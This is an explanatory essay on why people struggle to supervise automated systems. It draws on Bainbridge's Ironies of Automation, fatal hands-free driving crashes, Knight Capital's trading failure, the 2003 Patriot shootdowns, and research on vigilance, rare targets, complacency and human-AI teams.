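# Designing automated systems so that people are not asked to supervise machines they cannot check

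## What supervising a machine involves, and what puts the supervisor at a disadvantage

Many automated systems have a person who watches them and must step in if they go wrong. A computer keeps the temperatures and flows in a chemical plant steady while an operator monitors the panels. An autopilot flies an aircraft while the pilots monitor the instruments, and a car steers itself along the motorway while the driver watches the road.

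Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued for more than forty years that supervising a machine is harder than it looks, and that under some conditions nobody can do it. The machine may work too fast to follow. It may fail so rarely that the supervisor's attention drifts, or so suddenly that nobody has time to react. A designer who relies on a person as the last safeguard therefore needs to know what that person can do.

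### The demands of the job

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a driver was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise. Ford's hands-free system steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road and detecting both hazards and failures of the automation. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the same lane. A Chevrolet in front of the Ford quickly changed lanes and missed the Honda, but the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which examines this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia, notes that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

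The Ford driver had to know what the car should be doing, notice that it was doing something else, work out what was wrong, choose a response, and carry it out in time.

Everyone knows that a car on a motorway should not run into a stopped one, but in a process plant it can be hard to know what correct behaviour looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gives the example of batch processes, in which the variables have to follow a particular path over time. A temperature that is right ten minutes into the batch may be badly wrong at forty minutes. She points out that the operator then needs either special training or a display that shows the current target.

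Deviations can also be hard to notice because a good controller can hide them. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve wider to compensate, so the temperature stays on target and the panel looks normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage" because the automatic system counteracts the change until the trend is beyond control. Plants have traditionally tried to keep operators alert by making them write readings in a log, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

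The supervisor must then diagnose the problem. A partly automated car that pulls to the left may have a sticking brake or may have misread a lane marking, and these need different responses. If an operator takes over a plant by hand after months of watching and the process starts to swing, the cause may be the original fault or the operator's own clumsy correction, and the instruments show the same thing either way.

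How the supervisor should respond depends on what the machine is doing at the time. In many plants the operator can shut the process down, but a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying. Written procedures help only with failures that somebody foresaw. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Finally, the supervisor has to respond in time. A car travelling at 74.7 mph covers about 67 metres while its driver looks at a screen for two seconds.

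The supervisor has to manage all five, and a lapse in any one of them can be enough to cause a crash. The lapse came early in San Antonio, where the NTSB found that the Ford's infotainment system had distracted its driver, who was relying too heavily on the automation and failed to respond to the Honda. The Chevrolet's driver, who met the Honda moments earlier, did respond. This suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided it, although the Chevrolet may have blocked the Ford driver's view until it moved aside. The investigators also judged that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night, which would leave the driver as the only safeguard.

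### Supervision, on paper and in fact

Here, a supervisor is a person who watches an automated system at work and must correct it or take over when it fails. (Bainbridge calls this person the operator, and uses "supervisor" for the senior colleague whom the operator calls for help.) SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, distinguishes supervising a feature from monitoring it, which means checking how it performs. A driver who supervises a feature also responds to its inappropriate actions and completes whatever part of the driving it leaves undone.

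Supervision is nominal when it exists on paper but the person has no realistic chance of carrying it out. For example, an official might have to approve four hundred automated benefit decisions in a working day, with only the outcomes on the screen. An organisation chart would still show the official as the decision-maker, but they would have little more than a minute for each decision and nothing to check it against.

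The SAE vocabulary cannot reveal this gap and was not meant to. It assigns roles according to the design of the system, so a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". That is sensible for a set of definitions, but it means that a label such as "driver" or "supervisor" does not show whether anyone is watching or is able to.

Negligence and nominal supervision are easy to confuse after an accident, because in both cases the supervisor did nothing. They differ in what a reasonably diligent person could have done in the same seat. The San Antonio crash falls between the two. Nothing prevented the driver from looking up, but the NTSB also faulted the camera system that Ford uses to check on drivers, because a brief glance at the road was enough to reset its distraction timer, and a driver could look away repeatedly without an adequate check.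 If most people in that seat would eventually stop watching, the requirement to watch is close to nominal, regardless of the owner's manual. How many people stop, and how soon, has to be measured.

### Two kinds of disadvantage

Some supervisors are willing and alert and still cannot do the job, because the machine has something that they lack.

A supervisor has an epistemic disadvantage when he or she lacks the information or knowledge to tell whether the machine is right. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", for example, relies on cameras and should warn the driver when conditions such as fog make visibility too poor for it. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, US regulators have evidence that the system can fail to detect the problem and give the warning. They also know of incidents in which it never detected the vehicle ahead, or lost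 track of it. The driver can see the fog but not whether the software still registers the car in front, and by the time the system's behaviour makes this clear, the gap between the cars may have closed. The regulators' investigation covers more than 3.2 million vehicles and had not reached a conclusion when the article appeared.

A supervisor is at a computational disadvantage when they cannot process information as fast, or across as many variables, as the machine does. Someone watching a program buy and sell shares thousands of times a minute may understand its rules completely and have every trade on the screen, but the trades go by too quickly to check. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer has taken over those decisions because it makes them faster and on more dimensions than people can.

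A supervisor's disadvantage is computational if they could reach a sound verdict with the screen paused and an afternoon to study it. It is epistemic if the extra time would not help, because the screen doesn't show the decisive fact or the supervisor could not interpret it. The two disadvantages need different remedies, which can conflict. Extra displays help a supervisor who lacks information but burden one who already has too much.

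### What the driving levels ask of a person

Driving has the most precise public vocabulary for what the person and the machine must each do. SAE's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself anywhere a person could. The levels that matter for supervision are 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
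|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, notice failures unprompted, correct them | The failure goes uncorrected |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and issues a request when a person must take over | Respond to the request in good time | The car may be able to stop by itself, but the level does not require it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and deals with its own failures | Nothing | The car brings itself to a stable stop |

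*Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "you ride". Level 3 is more delicate because the person need not supervise while the system is driving, but must be what SAE International calls receptive, meaning they can reliably turn their attention to a signal. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without having monitored it. The person must also react to failures that are obvious without an alert, such as a burst tyre.

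A car's level depends on the division of roles between driver and system that the manufacturer designed, so an outsider cannot establish it by testing the car. Neither hands-free operation nor the product's name determines the level. BlueCruise is hands-free and Tesla's system is called "Full Self-Driving", but both are Level 2.

*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported that regulators were looking into 62 complaints about Teslas that broke traffic laws in this mode. The regulators said many drivers in accidents reported that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Drivers have an interest in saying so after a crash. But even if they are right, a Level 2 driver has to be ready to act without a warning, because the system can recognise and respond to only some events on the road and the standard leaves the rest to the driver.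 Tesla has said in its defence that it repeatedly told drivers to stay ready to intervene at all times. That instruction does not show that people can stay ready for hours while supervising a system that mostly drives well.

### Where the idea comes from

Bainbridge first presented *Ironies of Automation* at a conference in Baden-Baden in 1982, and the engineering journal *Automatica* published it the following year. The five-page paper bases its argument on other people's studies of plant operators and flight crews, and reports no experiment of its own. The argument remains relevant, although the control rooms it described have since been replaced.

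Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to remove them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose with human abilities in mind. These usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over in abnormal conditions. So the more advanced the system, the more may depend on the operator, who no longer gets the everyday practice that once prepared them for these tasks. Bainbridge calls the resulting job one of the worst types, very boring and very responsible. She mentions a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, but it fits her point that operators want to know they could take over if they had to.

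Researchers later applied the argument to machine learning, where the supervisor may be a judge who is given a computed risk score. They divide the supervisor's difficulties into four problems. One is the capacity problem, which covers the two disadvantages already described, in that the machine does more than a person can follow or understand. Another is the attention problem, which is that people cannot keep watching closely when almost nothing happens, even if they try.

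The attitude problem is that people come to trust a machine they have seen work well for a long time. They check it less (automation complacency) or accept its output over other evidence, including their own correct judgement (automation bias). Bainbridge mentioned this only briefly, and most of the research on it came later. The last problem, currency, is that skills do not stay current without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may be a novice again when an emergency comes.

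These problems can make one another worse. For example, a judge who cannot follow how a score was produced has more reason to defer to it. The problems are still worth distinguishing, because fixing one may not fix the others. A perfectly transparent machine would solve much of the capacity problem, but its supervisor could still be bored, too trusting and out of practice. In San Antonio the problem was attention and attitude, since recognizing a stationary Honda takes no special capacity.

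### Help, a different job, or no supervisor

A designer who takes these problems seriously has to decide whether to help the supervisor, give them a different job, or make them unnecessary.

After the Ford crashes, American investigators mostly recommended helping drivers supervise the system. In announcing its findings, the NTSB (2026) called for driver-monitoring systems that detect distraction better, federal performance standards, and changes to BlueCruise that would curb speeding and improve drivers' attention. Bainbridge had already identified a limit to this kind of help in control rooms. A display of the correct values lets the operator judge the process, but a computer that can generate those values can also compare them with the actual ones, and an operator who expects no failure will not watch the display anyway.

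The second course is to divide the work so that the person keeps an active part in it and regularly uses their attention and skill. The third is to have the machine reach a safe state by itself, as Level 4 systems do, and as any plant does that can shut itself down safely. Bainbridge thought shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap.

There are still serious reasons to keep the supervisor. Bainbridge expected people to remain around automated systems permanently, partly because some operations cost more to automate than the product is worth, and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems without people. Even a bad supervisor can be safer than none if the machine is not good enough to run alone. If Ford had relieved the driver in San Antonio of the duty to watch and changed nothing else, nothing on board would likely have stopped the car.

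Bainbridge wrote that the right answer depends on such things as how complex the process is, how fast it changes, how often it or its controller fails, and how easily it can stop. A car on a motorway is a hard case by those tests. Its situation changes within seconds, it may go many trips without a failure, and if it stops in a live lane it becomes an obstacle to the drivers behind it.

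## Checking a machine that is faster or better informed

Suppose a supervisor is wide awake, in good practice and no more trusting of the machine than it deserves. Bainbridge argued that checking the machine may still be beyond them. Her argument fills two short paragraphs and is easier to test as a series of steps:

1. If someone can write out the rules for a decision in full, a computer can apply them faster than a person, to more variables and with more precise criteria.
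2. The plant has a computer because of these advantages.
3. So the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. The operator can only judge, from a step further back, whether its decisions look acceptable.
5. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it can be good enough to pick out the acceptable ones.

She concludes: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

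In step 3 the machine is faster than the person, and in step 5 it is better informed, so pausing the process would help only with step 3. Suppose a refinery's computer cuts the feed rate when an experienced operator would have raised it. The computer may have detected a pattern across forty sensors that the operator missed, or it may have a fault. The operator would be surprised in either case, and may not be able to tell which it is even with more time.

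Bainbridge was thinking of computers that follow rules somebody wrote. A system that has learned from data has no written rules for its supervisor to check its behaviour against, so the supervisor starts at step 4.

### Where checking is easier than deciding

An operator can often check a decision without making it again, contrary to what step 3 assumes. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 is the answer. A program may search for an hour to find a school timetable that no teacher could have built, but a clerk can still see whether it puts somebody in two rooms at once. Mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. Programmers can run a test suite, a set of inputs with known right answers, on code they have not read. However, the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, which becomes a serious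 difficulty when AI agents write the code.

People can check some outcomes by looking, such as whether a car has parked inside the bay. This helps only if the outcome appears while there is still time to act on it.

Easy checks also tend to establish less than the machine's buyer wanted. The clerk can show that the timetable has no clashes, but not that it is the best one possible. If the school bought the program to get the best timetable, Bainbridge's argument still holds for that part of the job.

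Anyone who can recognise an error can abort a machine's task, but correcting its output takes someone about as capable as the machine. Designers do not always take advantage of this difference. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) looked at a published catalogue of ways to involve people in machine-learning systems and found none in which the person aborts the task instead of correcting it.

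Step 5 also has an exception when the person has information the machine lacks. The computer may make better use of the sensor readings than any operator could, but the operator may have walked past a leaking joint that has no sensor. This operator needs to know that the leak is missing from the computer's data, but does not need better judgement than the computer. Few displays show what a machine has not taken into account.

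### Four million trades in 45 minutes

Share trading looks like the clearest case of a machine too fast to check. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its high-speed order router malfunctioned. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

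That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to inspect. Inspecting them one by one would not have helped much, since each was an unremarkable purchase or sale. The mistake became obvious only in the total. The controls that the SEC found missing included a simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so viewers had to know them already. The screen also raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that named the router and the error, but Knight had not designed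 them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

The people watching Knight's trading could not process individual trades as fast as the system made them, and nothing could have removed this computational disadvantage. They also had an epistemic disadvantage, because Knight had designed its screens without the information they needed to check the totals.

### What to put in front of the supervisor

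Bainbridge concluded that if an operator must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the operator can understand, at a speed the operator can keep up with, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement began.

Slowing a machine down so that a person can follow it can remove much of the benefit of using a computer. An order router that ran at reading speed would be useless. When the machine cannot be slowed down, the supervisor has to check something other than its decisions, such as a total, a limit or a result. For every output that a person must approve, the designer should be able to name the check the person will carry out and show that it fits into the time available, because without such a check the approval is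 only a formality.

What the supervisor has to check should then determine what the display shows. A limit should appear next to the figure it applies to, and at Knight the number of orders coming in should have appeared next to the number going out. If the supervisor is there to contribute outside knowledge, the display should list the information the machine used, so that the supervisor can see what was missing. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A gradual decline in performance, which engineers often admire as "graceful degradation", is hard for a supervisor to spot.

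Even a good check takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Some failures develop within seconds, which leaves no time for a check. Bainbridge thought these required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

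### When the person and the machine disagree

Many supervisors have no separate check of this sort. They form their own opinion of the case and compare it with the machine's, as a doctor might with a program that reads scans. When the two differ, even a very good doctor can be wrong to overrule the program.

Suppose a machine choosing between two options is right 99% of the time and a person is right 95% of the time, and assume for now that their errors are independent. Because there are only two options, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Only the machine is right in 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%, of cases, and only the person is right in 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. They therefore disagree in 5.9% of cases, and the machine is right in about 84% of those (4.95 / 5.9).

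In 10,000 decisions, that makes 590 disagreements. The machine is right in 495 of them and the person in 95. The machine makes 100 errors on its own. If the person overrules it every time they disagree, the final answer is always the person's, and errors rise to 500.

Overriding helps only if the person can tell which disagreements are likely to be among the 95. Since 495 is about 5.2 times 95, the reason for overriding must be more than 5.2 times as likely to arise when the machine is wrong as when it is right. Feeling sure is a good enough reason only if it meets this test. A pharmacist, for example, might overrule a dosing program only when she knows of something missing from the patient's record. If this happens in 60% of the cases where she is right and the program is wrong, and in 5% of those where the program is right, she corrects 57 errors and introduces about 25, so the total falls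 from 100 to 68. If she also acts on hunches, and overrules the program in 20% of the cases where it is right, she introduces 99 errors and the total rises to 142.

Some errors may also do more harm than others. If going ahead and stopping are each the right choice equally often, and wrongly going ahead does more than about five times the harm of wrongly stopping, a person who overrules the machine only to stop it can reduce the harm even while making more mistakes. This is a reason to give a less accurate person a stop button, provided that stopping is safe.

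The weakest assumption in the example is that the person and the machine make errors independently. A person who works from the same data as the machine will often be misled by the same blurred scan or the same wrong entry in a file. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and changes only how many of the machine's 100 errors the person also makes.

| Machine errors that the person shares | Disagreements in 10,000 decisions | Machine right when they disagree | Errors on which both agree |
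|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent) | 590 | 84% | 5 |
| 50 | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| 100 | 400 | 100% | 100 |

In the bottom row, overriding the machine can only do harm. Agreement is also worth less as the overlap grows, because the person approves more of the machine's mistakes. A second opinion based on the same file may add almost no protection.

Giving the person and the machine different data makes their errors more independent, so somebody could catch more of them. But even when the two never make the same mistake, the machine is right in 83% of disagreements, so the person still needs a way to recognise when it is wrong.

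### What experiments with people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems performed together and alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread among individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

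The combinations of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. AI usually helped the people, but on average the experimenters would have had better results by using only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite effects, and the difference matters for supervision. Where the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better alone, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on different tasks that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. As an explanation,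 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That fits the arithmetic of disagreement, although the comparison does not prove it.

The type of task also mattered. The combination of person and AI performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, which is a problem for designers who hope better explanations will make supervision work.

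Most of these experiments predate the spread of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative systems and used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. This produced 1,955 results from 420 papers, and almost none of the results came from studies in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

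Combinations did better in both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but only three experiments in the earlier analysis divided the work this way. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone. People may simply have followed a better AI more often, so this does not show that explanations help anyone catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, since studies with divided work may differ in other ways too. They also warn that the AI agents may have missed or misread studies, and they themselves audited only 30 papers at each stage.

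These experiments are an uncertain guide for someone who runs a power station. Their results vary greatly, and a designer may be able to identify the "better of the two" baseline only afterwards. The experiments also mostly score average performance, while a safety supervisor is there to catch the rare catastrophic error. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents an explosion is worth having. But the supervisor must be able to recognise that error, and the fake-review result gives little reason to assume they can when the machine is the better judge.

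### How much influence the person has

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish this formally from other arrangements. They use the theory of computation's oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (here, a person) and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave the machine with different possible results, and the option of an emergency stop does not count.

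In *trivial monitoring* the machine makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In an *endpoint action* the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. For example, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. *Involved interaction* allows many real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner might go back and forth over where to go, when to leave and how often to stop.

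In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring is a total function, meaning the machine computes a result for every input without help. An endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a problem into a single question and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can ask repeatedly, using each answer to choose the next question. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because, with the same person to consult, a Turing reduction can solve more problems than a many-one reduction. They add that each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones.

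The scheme helps expose sham arrangements. For example, a form with twelve boxes for an official to fill in is still trivial monitoring if the software ignores the boxes. But a person can influence a result without improving it. The formalism doesn't include the person's error rate, and someone who is right less often than the machine can do damage at every query. It also leaves out time and fatigue. Formally, a single choice from about a million options can replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but the paper acknowledges that only the questions are practical for a person. The paper also lists ways in which involved interaction can fail, including unclear roles, accumulated bias and a busy exchange that hardly affects the output.

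In trivial monitoring, the person only has to recognise an error and stop the machine. This may be enough supervision if errors are easy to see and stopping is safe.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator intervenes. Both modes count as trivial monitoring under the formal scheme if the operator only says yes or no, but a confused operator who does nothing prevents the system from firing only in semi-automatic mode.

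As the Tornado descended toward its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes these criteria as very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not only those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they launched.

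Almost everything the crew could consult came from the machine they were supposed to be checking, so they had little outside evidence that could justify overruling it. Patriot had sent the aircraft an electronic identification request, but a fault on board probably prevented the encrypted reply. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of who was in the air. The Ministry of Defence thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

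Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch. When interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile hit the F-18. The check depended on the officer knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had either forgotten or never known.

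The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless concluded that operators should have more involvement and control. Its case rests partly on how far friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the period, while nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is a tiny error rate per sortie, but Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, so nearly one in five was a mistake. A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often that symbol is wrong, and a system that identifies almost every aircraft correctly can still be wrong about a large share of the few targets it selects for attack.

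Hawley is more doubtful about what operators can do with extra control. He thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that it is often unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions to its procedures and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. That makes sense for aircraft, where a minute and a second source of information might be enough to check a classification. Ballistic missiles often leave less time. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force insisted on authorising every Patriot shot itself. Hawley says this was often too slow to be practical against ballistic missiles, though no more came.

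## Watching for failures that rarely happen

The Patriot crews at least knew when they had something to check, because a symbol appeared on their screen. Many supervisors get no such cue. They watch a machine that works properly for hours or months and must notice for themselves when it fails.

People supervising a machine may miss a rare failure because they have been watching for too long, because they hardly ever see one, or because the machine has seemed to manage well without them. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others. Experimenters have found that long watches and rare targets cause misses even in volunteers who have no machine to trust, so it is misleading to call all three causes complacency, as people often do.

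### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem to find the best length of shift, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. In his "Clock Test", a six-inch pointer moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and volunteers had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance.

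*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments of this kind, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be seeing less, or may have become more reluctant to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. It measures sensitivity as

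d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose someone begins a watch by detecting 80% of signals and raising a false alarm on 5% of harmless events. An hour later the figures are 65% and 1.8%. In both cases d′ is about 2.5, so this person can tell signals from harmless events as well as before but now wants stronger evidence before speaking up.

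Many experiments have found this pattern, perhaps because volunteers learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. A break may restore a person's sensitivity, but they will still know that the alarm is nearly always false.

Mackworth's percentages do not apply directly to a control room, because his signal vanished at once, whereas a gauge in a plant may stay wrong until somebody fixes it. Signals that last longer are easier to detect. Experiments with several displays have had mixed results. In one, where volunteers watched three displays, detection began to decline from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources to watch, detection declined slightly or not at all over several hours, though people still missed many signals. These results suggest that long watches often make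 detection worse, and that detection can be poor even when it does not decline.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can search for as long as they like. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner on pictures in which they found nothing when tools were rare.

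People may have made some of these misses by pressing "no" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the effect of rarity disappeared when volunteers could take back an answer. Wolfe and his colleagues then used harder images and found that people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct their answers.

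Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms with known outcomes into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a test session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%. Knowing they were being tested may have made them more careful, but the comparison is strong evidence that the problem extends beyond student volunteers.

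The failures a supervisor watches for can be far rarer than one in a hundred. Experiments at such rates are hardly practical, since if one picture in 10,000 showed a failure, a volunteer would have to look at 200,000 pictures to see 20 failures.

### Machines that seem to manage

The classic experiments on automation complacency used a simple flight simulation. In the version described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 volunteers kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel pumps by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Each ten-minute block contained 16 of these faults. The volunteers had to catch the ones the computer missed, but the researchers also told them to focus on the two manual tasks.

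For half of the volunteers, the computer's performance was constant: it caught 14 faults in every block for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. Volunteers whose computer varied were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose computer was constant. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

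*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported experiments with 40 people in which the gap emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of the computer's reliability.

How well volunteers monitored the computer in these experiments depended on whether its performance stayed constant. Those whose computer always caught 14 faults did no worse than those whose computer always caught 9, though the experiments are often taken to show that people watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is. Later experiments with more realistic levels of reliability did find that high reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring got worse as operators gained experience.

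The volunteers also may not have done anything wrong. Someone with two manual jobs may be sensible to neglect gauges that a computer mostly looks after. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. A driver supervising a car officially has no second task, but usually has a phone that can compete for their attention in the same way.

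Even the better computer in the 1992 experiment left the volunteer two faults to catch every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. The two rates differ by a factor of about 120 million, so applying the laboratory results to such systems requires a very large extrapolation.

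Trust may not explain all of the inattention either. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect, but supervisors of unreliable machines may get bored too.

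### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether inattention is the whole problem, which designers could then solve by making supervisors look. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers met an obstacle at the end of their run that the car would not avoid.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these runs. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself at up to 70 km/h behind another car, but a safety driver in the back seat was in control. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and to intervene whenever necessary, and had given objects in the lane as an example of what the system could not handle. Sixty of the 76 participants had received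 detailed classroom training on this, and the other 16 had received written instructions. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder on the instrument panel, and a more insistent one if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

After 30 minutes the Volvo came over a crest, and the driver could see a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from it. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

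Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and all 21 were looking at the object when they hit it. None of them braked, and only about half began to steer. Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 (30%) crashed, as did 12 of the 46 (26%) who did not have to.

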